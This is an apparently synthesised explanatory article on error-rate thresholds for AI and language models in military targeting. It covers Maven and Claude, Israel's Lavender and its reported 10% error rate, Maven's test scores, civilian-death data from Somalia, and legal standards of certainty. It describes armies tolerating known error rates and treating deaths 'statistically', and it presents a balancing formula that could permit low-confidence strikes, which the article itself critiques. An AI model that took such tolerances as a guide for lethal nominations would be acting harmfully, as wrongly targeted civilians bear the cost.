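# Error-rate thresholds for language models in lethal targeting decisions

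## What a language model does before a strike, and what counts as an error

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to help with targeting, the work of choosing what to attack and how. Some of that software now consists of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model can summarise a hundred intelligence reports on a building, answer an officer's questions about it, or draft the case for bombing it. An error-rate threshold is a limit on how often the model may make mistakes in these tasks. If the model exceeds the limit, the force does not put it to use, or stops using it. Setting a threshold requires deciding what counts as a mistake and what total to count mistakes against. Both decisions depend on which steps the model performs before a strike.

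Software of this sort is called a decision support system. It gathers and analyses data and recommends actions to people, who make the decision. Such systems have existed for decades, and the early ones follow fixed rules. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always returns the same answer for the same figures. Systems that learn from data are harder to check, because it is often difficult to trace how their inputs lead to their outputs. Nadibaidze and colleagues are also wary of the word "support", because it implies that the software improves human decisions. Sometimes the software makes them worse, and measuring its error rate is one way to find out whether it does.

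### The steps from data to strike

American doctrine, *Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018), describes targeting as a six-phase cycle that runs from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the results. The phases overlap and repeat, so the cycle is easier to explain with one target. Suppose a warehouse on the edge of a town may hold enemy rockets.

Satellites, drones, intercepted calls and informants supply the data. Analysts then work out what a building is and what it does for the enemy, and open an electronic folder on it. If the commander sees a high risk that the analysts are wrong, or thinks the building may serve civilians as well as soldiers, intelligence agencies can vet it. Vetting is optional, and according to the doctrine, vetting every target would overload the agencies. The commander still has the authority to attack if the agencies express doubt.

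A certified analyst measures the coordinates of the point where the weapon should land. In a step the doctrine calls validation, a board or similar body checks the warehouse against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, a force's own orders on when it may fire. Staff also keep a no-strike list of hospitals, schools and other protected places. If the warehouse passes, it goes onto a list of valid targets, and subordinate commands nominate the ones they want to hit in a given period. Staff rank the nominations, match weapons to them and estimate the collateral damage, or harm to civilians and their property. The commander approves, rejects or changes the ranked list. Before the attack, the force checks again that the target is what and where the folder says. Afterwards, it assesses what the weapon hit and whether to strike again.

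Some targets appear without warning, such as a rocket launcher on a road. The force then does the same work quickly, usually that day. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same diligence in these cases but accept that the force may know the target in less detail.

### Where a language model enters

The best public description of a working system is of Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for targeting. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video and put a yellow box around possible targets. A separate recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other forces that could carry out a strike. Neither is a language model. The language models answer questions in plain English, work through documents that users upload, look for patterns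 over time in thousands of computer-vision detections, and suggest courses of action. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies also advertise them for writing briefings and draft reports, and drafting a report on a warehouse is not very different from drafting a nomination of it as a target.

*Measuring the Machines that Kill*, by benvanroo, a former contributor to Maven who now runs a company selling AI software to the Pentagon, argues that Claude, the Anthropic model that first supplied Maven's language functions, sits on top of an older system that already worked. It says Claude does not detect objects in images, process radar data or pair weapons with targets. Claude helps most with sorting lawful targets from unlawful ones, because that step requires reading rules of engagement, legal opinions and reports about civilians against one another. benvanroo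 guesses that the model adds five to ten percentage points of accuracy there. The figure is an illustration, not a measurement, but the reasoning behind it is plausible, and it implies that a language model is most useful at the same step where its failures are most lethal.

Sources disagree about whether the model also ranks targets. benvanroo thinks that Claude "almost certainly" did not do so in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the US command for the Middle East used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise targets. The military has not published the workflow that would settle this. The answer matters for an error-rate threshold because testing a model's summaries reveals little about how well it ranks targets.

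The division of labour between language models and other software also varies. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) mentions an American start-up that advertised a chatbot to help choose the munition for a given target, a task that other software does in Maven. The models themselves also change, and an error rate measured on one model does not apply to its replacement. During 2026 the Pentagon told its contractors to remove Claude from their military products, an order that Anthropic challenged in court. The Pentagon also reached agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI and Google to bring their technology onto classified networks.

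A language model can do damage without proposing a target. In *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional walk-through by the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, a phone enters an area under surveillance and sends a text message, which software translates as "launching soon". The analyst does not speak the dialect and the translator is off duty. Other programs then match the phone to a man, give him a risk score of seven out of ten, enough to class him as an enemy fighter, and label the people loading a truck as men of military age. The language model in this story only translates and sorts text, but its translation triggers an emergency procedure that leaves the analyst three minutes to review everything else. If the translation is wrong, anyone counting bad target nominations will probably attribute the error to the risk score.

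A similar case occurred outside fiction in the spring of 2026, when a false intelligence report circulated across the US military. It said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) attributes the false report to the use of AI, citing unnamed sources.

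In all these cases, a person must act on the model's output before a weapon is used. This separates decision support from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention after someone activates them. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish the two by how a mistake leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a soldier attacks the civilian unless something stops it. The same mistake by a decision support system leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. An error rate therefore measures bad advice for decision support and bad attacks for autonomous weapons.

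The distinction between weapons that a person fires and weapons that fire by themselves is less clear than it sounds, because the same equipment can do both. The American Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself. Even when a person makes the decision, they add little protection if they approve whatever appears on the screen. One reason people may do this is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without weighing contrary evidence.

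### Six kinds of error

The case of the warehouse can go wrong in at least six ways, and each would have to slip past a different check.

| Kind of error | What it looks like | What ought to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong identity | The model merges reports about two different warehouses | Positive identification from sensors |
| Wrong legal status | The building is a medical store, which the law protects | Legal validation and the no-strike list |
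| Wrong place | The rockets exist, but in the building next door | Measurement of the coordinates |
| Out-of-date information | The rockets left years ago and a school moved in | A fresh look before the attack |
| Invented or omitted facts | A summary cites a phone call that nobody made, or drops the report that the rockets had gone | Comparison with the original reports |
| Wrong estimate of civilians | The model describes the street as empty when families sleep there | The collateral damage estimate, if it draws on other evidence |

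These kinds of error can overlap. As benvanroo describes, a language model can turn old information into an omission. In a database, a reader can see that a field is empty or that a record dates from 2013. A model that turns the same records into a confident paragraph can hide both the gap and the date. Every statement in the paragraph may match a record and still leave the reader with a false belief about the building as it stands today.

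A single "error rate" can leave out many kinds of error. In press reports, the phrase usually means the share of nominations that are false positives, meaning nominations of people or objects that the attacker may not lawfully attack. This measure counts a lawful target with the wrong coordinates as a success. It also counts a lawful target as a success when the estimate of nearby civilians is far too low, although that low estimate may make an attack on the target unlawful. If the model nominates a warehouse because of an invented phone call, the nomination counts as correct as long as the warehouse holds rockets. If the model confuses one enemy officer with another, this serious mistake isn't counted either, because the officer it nominated is still a lawful target.

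The error rate also doesn't show whether the errors resemble one another, which benvanroo lists among the things that nobody measures. Reviewers may learn to spot eight wrong nominations one by one if the causes are unrelated, but they may miss all eight if the errors come from the same stale map, since they may be looking at that map too.

### Counting the errors

An invented example illustrates the basic rates. A system examines 1,000 buildings, 120 of which are lawful targets. It nominates 100 buildings as targets.

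| | Nominated | Not nominated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets | 92 | 28 | 120 |
| Civilian buildings | 8 | 872 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Eight of the 100 nominations, or 8%, are wrong. The false-positive rate is the fraction of civilian buildings examined that the system wrongly nominates, here 8 out of 880, or about 0.9%. The 28 lawful targets it failed to nominate are misses, or false negatives, which can also lead to harm because rockets that nobody finds can still be fired. The base rate is the fraction of everything examined that is a lawful target, here 120 out of 1,000, or 12%.

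A company could advertise this system as wrong about fewer than one in a hundred civilian buildings, and a critic could reply that one in every twelve or thirteen nominations is a civilian building. Both claims would be correct, and both would refer to the same eight buildings. If a rule allows "no more than 1% error" without naming the rate, the system passes under the company's measure but fails under the critic's.

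The table also rests on two assumptions. The first is that somebody knows the ground truth, the best available answer to what each building really was. The second is that people agree on what a nomination is. Here, a nomination puts forward a person, object or place as a target for a human to approve or reject. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use the word both when analysts first propose a building for study and when a command later picks from targets that have passed legal validation. The first list should contain more mistakes because fewer people have checked it. Allies may also disagree on what a target is. NATO's joint targeting doctrine covers anything against which a force can use lethal or non-lethal means, and the United States has entered a formal reservation because its own definition is narrower. Two armies could therefore report the same percentage after counting different things.

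Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so answers given with 90% confidence are correct about 90% of the time. Abstention means declining to give an assessment because the evidence is insufficient or the model's confidence is too low.

### What a threshold could attach to

The smallest unit is one model output, such as a summary or a translation. Outputs are plentiful and fairly easy to check against their sources, which makes this the most practical level at which to test a language model by itself. But a low error rate per output can mislead. If a nomination draws on twenty outputs, each with an independent 1% chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one containing an error is about 18%. Many of those errors will be harmless, but the percentage alone does not show how many.

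A threshold on nominations comes closer to what people fear, and it tests the language model together with the image detection and everything else that fed the nomination. A threshold on approved strikes also tests the human reviewers. In the invented example, if reviewers reject four of the eight wrong nominations and none of the good ones, 96 strikes are approved and four of them are wrong, which is about 4%. If reviewers catch nothing, the rate stays at 8%. A force that meets its limit because reviewers catch errors may have careful officers and a poor model, in which case its error rate will rise when the officers have less time.

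The largest unit is a whole campaign. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran and 13,000 within a month. These figures do not show how many strikes were errors or how many targets were first suggested by a machine. If 1% of 13,000 strikes hit something that the attacker had no right to attack, that is 130 wrong strikes; at 8% it is 1,040. A ceiling on the error rate allows the number of wrong strikes to grow as fast as the campaign does. A commander who instead caps the number at ten for such a month needs an error rate below one in a thousand, and a lower one still if the pace picks up.

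## Error rates that militaries are reported to have accepted

No armed force is known to have announced a maximum error rate for its targeting software. The available evidence consists of testimony from soldiers, a few test scores that reached the press, and counts of strikes and deaths from which outsiders try to infer how well the software performed. The most detailed testimony is about an Israeli system called Lavender, and the 10% error rate that soldiers attribute to it is probably the best-known figure on the subject.

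### Lavender

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, reports the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who used AI to generate targets in the Gaza war. They said the software, called Lavender, used surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to give almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the traits of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for the same traits in the rest of the population. Lavender does not work like a language model, but it is relevant here because it nominated people as targets, and no other public case shows an army measuring the error rate of its nominations and then acting on the result.

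The army needed such software because it had widened its definition of a target. In earlier wars, officers built a case by hand against each senior commander before the air force bombed his home. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing this way, whatever his rank. That meant tens of thousands of men, many of whom nobody had been tracking. The army was also under pressure from above to strike more targets. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), an opinion article, repeats an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. The chief of staff said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and the prime minister asked why it had not struck 5,000, though the army did not have that many approved targets.

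According to the officers, whose account the AI Incident Database reprints, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, about two weeks into the war. The staff judged that about 90% of them really were affiliated with Hamas. The officers say the army then gave sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists, which held 37,000 people at their peak.

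From then on, officers did not have to ask why the software had marked someone, or look at the raw intelligence. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each name, enough to confirm that the target was a man. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice meant that the software had probably made a mistake. B. says most mistakes occurred because a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. The one remaining check could catch a phone passed to a wife, but it was nearly useless against this most common error.

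The officers knew the software made errors and had reasons for using it anyway. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one of them told Abraham. Another thought an officer's time was worth spending on a senior commander but not on a junior militant, so the army should accept the software's margin of error for junior militants. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This argument is plausible, since grieving soldiers may well choose targets badly, but testing it requires a figure for how often the soldiers were wrong, and none of the officers gives one.

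In a written response to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. The IDF described the software as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it is not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. According to the IDF, its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition, and require a separate assessment of civilian harm for each strike.

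The IDF and the officers could both be right on some points, because the IDF is describing its directives and the officers are describing their shifts. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an Opinio Juris legal commentary comparing the two accounts, observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The IDF's denial that any system predicts who is a militant is harder to accept. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, who described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the colonel told the audience. The lecture concerned an operation in 2021, so it shows that such software existed but not how the army used it in Gaza. Only unnamed officers have attested to the 90% and the 20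 seconds. Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, repeats the Guardian's account of the sample, but that account probably comes from the same people.

### What 10% of 37,000 would mean

Lavender may have wrongly marked roughly 3,700 people (ten per cent of 37,000), but several factors could make the true number very different.

The sample was small. If staff checked 300 names and found 10% of them wrong, the true error rate for the whole list could plausibly be anywhere from about 6.5% to 13.5%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

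A bigger problem is that the list kept changing. Lavender gave people scores, and somebody had to choose the cut-off above which a person became a target. B. says that when officers ran short of targets, they attacked at a lower cut-off, and that the total "changed all the time" for this reason. People with lower scores are less likely to be militants, so an error rate measured at one cut-off does not hold at a lower one. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20,000 people scored above the first cut-off and 10% of them were misidentified. If the army then lowered the cut-off and added 17,000 people, of whom 25% were misidentified, the list would contain 6,250 errors, or about 17%. Anyone still quoting the 10% from the original sample would be understating the error rate.

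Then there is the question of what the checkers counted as correct. They were checking affiliation with Hamas, and one officer complained that nobody could say where affiliation ends. Is a man who left Hamas years ago still an operative? Is someone who helps out without a salary? A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that its training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. When officers set the bar low, the software returned police and civil defence workers. If the people checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they scored some wrong nominations as right ones, and the true rate was above 10% from the start. (Whether the law permits attacks at a 10% error rate is a separate matter.)

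Being on the list also does not mean that a person was attacked. Nobody has said how many of the 37,000 the air force struck, and the officers disagree about the timing. One says that mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two, and then stopped mainly to save bombs. If that is right, the bombing was ending just as the army approved the lists, and 3,700 would be far too high as a count of people wrongly attacked. Another says that the tracking software did include everyone Lavender had marked, tens of thousands of people, but only some weeks later.

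Other errors arise after the sample check and add to the count. A phone may change hands, or the target may leave home before the bomb arrives. Abraham's sources describe strikes on houses where the intended target was not present. A strike could therefore hit the wrong people even if the sample check had scored the target as correctly identified.

The 10% also leaves out most of the civilians who died. Two officers said that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Another gave the example of a house with one operative and ten civilians. In a hundred such houses, a 10% error rate would include ten wrongly marked men but not the other thousand people. The error rate looks even lower when calculated over the whole civilian population. If Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of more than two million civilians, its false-positive rate was about 0.16%, or one civilian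 in 600.

Israel used a second system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), to nominate buildings as targets. The Conversation cites an earlier +972 report that it generates targets "almost automatically", but no error rate for it has become public, only totals of targets attacked. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in Gaza after 35 days. Ben Daniel compares this with fewer than half as many in the 51 days of the 2014 war, which makes the daily pace about three times as high. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the army's use of AI was more about speed than accuracy, which fits what the officers told Abraham.

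### Project Maven's test scores

The United States has published more about its software than Israel has, though nothing as specific as Lavender's sample. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video for objects. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview with the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson about her book on the project, explains the need with a case in which five people stared at a drone feed all day and still missed a lot of what was on it.

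The first algorithm reached the Middle East that December. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, it was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. Maven also went to Somalia that month. In a second interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson says the algorithms there examined each frame of video separately, so the marks around objects flickered on and off, and that they marked everything. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. They returned to it after the Maven team sent someone to work beside them, and opinion began to shift when an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human had seen. Even so, Manson calls the software "extremely shonky for years after that".

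A detector with 80% accuracy can still produce an unusable screen. If it finds a truck in 80% of frames and the video runs at 30 frames a second, the truck goes unmarked in six frames every second. It is unclear whether the 80% was measured per frame, per object or per clip, so readers can infer little from it about what an analyst would have experienced.

Google, the project's first big contractor, did not renew its contract after its workers protested in 2018. The data company Palantir then built the Maven Smart System, which shows the detections and other intelligence on a digital map. Its first serious test came with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when American staff used it to find Russian forces and passed the locations to the Ukrainians. Manson says the AI performed poorly at first because nobody had adapted it to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The Americans gathered new satellite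 pictures and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight.

The best-known comparison with human analysts dates from 2024. The Kyiv Independent, relaying Bloomberg, reported that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. These scores are out of date because they describe image-recognition models from two or more years ago. They also don't measure wrong nominations. The wording suggests that soldiers were shown pictures of tanks and scored on how many they recognized. A system's score on such a test would not show how often it mistakes other objects, such as tractors, for tanks.

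Still, if the threshold were that software must do at least as well as soldiers, Maven would have failed by 24 percentage points on average and by more than 50 in snow. The army kept using and developing it, and the corps whose commander called Ukraine "our laboratory" did much of that work.

Finding a tank is also easier than judging whether someone may attack it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 strike near the village of Barisha, Syria, during the American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to the survivor, a farm labourer named Barakat, the three men inside were on their way home from work at an olive press. Barakat lost an arm and his two friends died. The US military rejected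 his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. Even if Barakat is right, the software made no error by the standard of the published tests, because it correctly detected a vehicle.

### Claude and the Iran war

By 2026 every American combatant command had the Maven Smart System, and Harper (2026) reports that it had more than 100,000 users. Manson agrees with benvanroo that Claude does not find targets in images. It speeds up the steps around that task. GZERO Media (2026), summarising an interview with Manson, reports that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day with them.

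It isn't clear what "process" covers, but it cannot mean strikes, because the total in the war with Iran rose from 1,000 targets on the first day to only about 6,000 by the tenth. Manson cites a Central Command figure of 7,800 in late March and more than 12,000 in early April, which is hard to reconcile with O'Connor's 13,000 after one month. O'Connor may be including Israeli strikes or may have the date slightly early. Manson also cautions that the pace of the first day was not necessarily due to AI, although Central Command credits AI with cutting some processes from hours or days to seconds.

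None of these sources gives an error rate for Claude, for Maven as a whole or for the strikes, but the figure of 5,000 nominations allows a rough estimate of how much checking was possible. Reviewing each nomination for twenty minutes would take more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Manson thinks the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding as the process speeds up. In O'Connor's article, the former State Department official Steven Feldstein similarly complains that operators have little time to review each target, and he predicts mistakes. Both are informed judgements rather than measurements. O'Connor notes that the Pentagon has yet to release its findings even on the strike that killed 156 civilians at a school in Minab.

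O'Connor also writes that by July the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Once the obvious lawful targets are gone, lawful targets make up a smaller share of what remains, so a larger share of the same software's nominations will be wrong. When officers in Gaza ran out of targets, they lowered the standard for choosing them. There is no report that the Americans did the same in Iran. But an error rate measured in the first week of a campaign may be out of date by the twentieth, even if the software has not changed.

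### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Without a published error rate, one can try to infer it from the harm. Shabibi did this for Somalia, using records from Airwars, which has tracked alleged American strikes there since 2007. In *Maven's dawn*, the version of the article on Airwars's own site, Shabibi (2026) follows Manson in dating Maven's arrival at an airbase in Somalia to December 2017, and compares the two years up to that date with the two years after it. The counts below are taken from Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

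| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths are therefore attributable to the extra strikes, and about 19 to the higher average number of deaths per strike. The number of strikes could have risen because AI software found more people to attack, or equally because the president wanted more strikes.

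The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians may be due to chance. The share rose from one in seven of 64 strikes, or about nine, to one in five of 153, or about 31. With numbers that small, a gap of this size would appear about one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed.

The article also raises a rival explanation. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept (2019) describes this as lifting Obama-era rules, and cites experts who thought that relaxed standards might explain some civilian deaths. The practical effect is uncertain. Truthout reports that the general in charge of US operations in Africa told journalists in April 2017 that he would keep the old criterion, a near-certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Either way, the designation complicates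 the comparison, because the last nine months of the "before" period already fell under the new policy.

The main problem for a causal reading is that, according to Manson, the first algorithms in Somalia worked so badly that analysts began ignoring them. Maven therefore had little influence there for part of the "after" period. Information about which strikes it did influence remains classified. Only the Pentagon could run a proper test, which would compare strikes that used AI with similar strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules.

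Shabibi concludes, more cautiously than the headline, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is correct and a fair reply to anyone who advertises AI as a protection for civilians. But the same data can't rule out that Maven reduced harm, because looser rules and a faster campaign would have hidden any improvement.

Even the number of civilians killed is disputed. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reports that Airwars had counted between 71 and 139 civilians killed in Somalia since 2007, while the official American figure was two. If a command had used the official figure to measure its software's error rate, the rate would have appeared close to zero.

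### Stated limits and tolerated errors

A stated threshold requires a number that somebody fixed before seeing the results, and a consequence if the software fails to meet it. Lavender comes closest, because the army measured its accuracy and made a decision based on the result. Abraham writes that the army authorised wide use when the results "had reached 90 percent accuracy", which could mean that 90% was the pass mark. But none of the officers says that anyone had set a pass mark in advance, or what would have happened if the sample had come back at 80%. They also don't mention a second sample after the definition of an operative widened. The army certainly did set a cut-off score for how suspicious a person had to look, which was lowered when officers needed more names. On this evidence, the army discovered the 10% error rate and then decided to tolerate it.

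The American cases provide even less evidence of an accepted error rate. "Near-certainty" is a stated standard, but it has no number attached and governs a commander's decision to strike, not the software that informs the decision. Nobody has reported that any of the scores of 80%, 60% and 30% was a condition for using Maven. No score or condition for use has been reported for Claude. There is no public equivalent of Lavender's sample or Maven's tank test for Russia or China.

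A limit on wrong nominations is also hard to apply if an army holds that its software never nominates anyone, because it then has no nominations in which to count errors. Manson says that during the war in Ukraine, American staff called what they sent to the Ukrainians "points of information", which kept it just short of the legal definition of a target, though the Ukrainians sometimes acted on one within seconds. The IDF similarly says that its database is not a list of people eligible for attack.

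Manson heard one explicit argument about how much error to accept, for weapons that would choose their own targets in a war with China. American planners expect to tolerate more mistakes at sea than in a city. They reason that commercial ships would have had time to leave a declared war zone, so algorithms that can tell only that something is there might be good enough, provided the planners keep their own vessels out of the way. The error rate would depend heavily on what share of the ships present were hostile. Suppose a hypothetical detector flags 90% of warships and 5% of civilian ships. Fewer than 1% of the ships it flags would be civilian if nine in ten ships present were hostile, but a third would be if only one in ten were. The planners' argument therefore depends on the civilian ships having left, and Manson reports no figure for how sure of that they would need to be.

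## How sure the law requires an attacker to be

Soldiers are rarely certain about who or what they are attacking, and the law of war does not require them to be. It requires them to find out what they reasonably can, and it forbids an attack when too much doubt remains. No treaty defines "too much" as a percentage, so a force that wants to set a maximum error rate for its targeting software has to work out what the legal standard implies.

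### The treaty rules

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under the principle of distinction in Article 48, armies must always distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against the military ones. An object is a military objective, and therefore a lawful target, only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. A warehouse full of rockets would normally pass this test. *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (Schmitt, 2026) applies the test to civilian infrastructure. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

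Article 57 also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one.

If doubt remains after checking whether someone is a civilian, Article 50 says "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52 has a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. In case of doubt, attackers must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action.

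Read literally, these two articles would forbid almost every attack on a fighter out of uniform, since some doubt nearly always remains. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that states have never understood the principle of distinction that way. They also reviewed the records of the conference that drafted the treaty, where Australia proposed presuming that a person was a civilian "until his status is otherwise established". Belgium and Britain proposed keeping the presumption until there were reasonable grounds to think the person was about to commit a hostile act. The delegates adopted neither wording and left open how much doubt rules out an attack.

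### States outside the treaty, and the American manual

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, according to Wikipedia's article on the treaty. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. These states must still follow customary law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. The duty to verify targets is probably one of those rules, in civil wars as well as wars between states, according to *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025).

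The United States accepts the principle of distinction as customary law, along with most of the treaty's other targeting rules. But in the 2016 edition of its Law of War Manual, the Pentagon denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status (quoted in Voss 2023, *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War*). It reversed this position in July 2023. Under the current section 5.4.3.2, commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

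The same section permits commanders to attack people or objects "even if they have some doubt", as long as they decide in good faith on the available information and take feasible precautions. Good faith here means "an honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective. What counts as reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians if the commander is wrong, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage.

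A new section on verification, 5.5.3, gives examples of feasible precautions, such as watching the target from a drone and reviewing previously approved targets at reasonable intervals. Such a review might reveal that an old rocket store is now a school. When time is short, commanders may act "at the speed of relevance" on a good-faith assessment of what they know.

The revision probably did not change how much evidence an attacker needs. Voss thinks both editions require the same amount, though presuming someone is a civilian may make officers more careful. Some military lawyers disliked the word "presumption" because soldiers ask whether a target is lawful, not whether they have rebutted a presumption. In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a commentary published by Articles of War, Schmitt takes the objection seriously but welcomes the change. Schmitt thinks the central question is when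 going ahead despite uncertainty becomes unreasonable, and the revised Manual answers it only with a list of circumstances.

### Phrases used in place of a number

Armies and experts have tried to describe the required confidence in words.

| Phrase | Where it applied | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable certainty | Rules-of-engagement cards for US ground forces in Afghanistan and Iraq | Soldiers needed this much confidence that a target was a legitimate military one |
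| Near certainty | US counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities, under a 2013 policy | Commanders needed it both about the target and that no non-combatant would be hurt |
| Substantial doubt | The British military's manual on the law of armed conflict | Only doubt of this degree, after assessing the information, gives a person the benefit of civilian status |
| Doubt that would stop a reasonable attacker | A Harvard-led expert manual on air and missile warfare | An attacker should hold fire if a reasonable attacker in the same position would |

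The American cards used "reasonable certainty" to define a better-known phrase, "positive identification". Schmitt and Schauss think "positive" misleads soldiers because it suggests a fixed level of certainty, and the law doesn't set one.

"Near certainty" was a policy that went beyond what the law required, so a president could relax it without breaking a treaty. It also applied only outside areas of active hostilities. President Trump reportedly exempted parts of Somalia in 2017 by declaring them such areas.

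Britain also holds that the rule on doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve the military situation. This is a large exception, because an attack that would be barred by doubt about the target in quiet conditions could be allowed, with the same level of doubt, when troops are under fire.

None of these phrases settles whether a 10% chance of error is acceptable. Many people would probably take "near certainty" to mean more than 90%, but the policy gave no figure, and two careful officers could disagree widely about what "reasonable certainty" means.

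### The dispute over a number

Schmitt and Schauss argue against any fixed threshold. In their view, an attacker may accept more doubt when the target matters more. For example, a commander may attack a suspected enemy chief of operations despite a degree of doubt that would be unacceptable for a suspected foot soldier. They express this as an inequality in which the value of the desired effect, multiplied by the chance of achieving it, must exceed the value of the unintended harm, multiplied by the chance of causing it.

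The inequality is easier to understand in a simplified case. Let p be the probability that the attacker has identified a person correctly, A the military value of killing him if he is a fighter, and H the harm of killing him if he is a civilian. Assume that the weapon is equally likely to kill him either way and that a fighter's death would have the intended effect. The attack is then permissible if

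p × A > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H / (A + H).

If the value of killing a fighter (A) equals the harm of killing a civilian (H), the attacker needs to be more than 50% sure that the target is a fighter. This threshold rises to 90% if A is a ninth of H, and falls to 10% if A is nine times H.

Schmitt and Schauss warn against using their formula this way. They say nobody can measure these values precisely, and offer the formula only as a way of thinking about a decision. They also accept that mere speculation can never justify an attack. Even so, the last result shows a weakness in pure balancing, because it could permit an attack on someone who is nine times as likely to be a civilian as a fighter. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that people whose status is in doubt count as civilians.

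Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, had already rejected this kind of balancing because of such implications. Haque proposes that, at a minimum, a soldier must reasonably believe that a person is a combatant before intentionally killing them, whatever the military advantage. In a later book, as Schmitt and Schauss summarise it, Haque adds that the evidence for this belief must clearly outweigh the evidence against it, and that there must be enough reliable evidence to justify forming a belief at all instead of suspending judgement.

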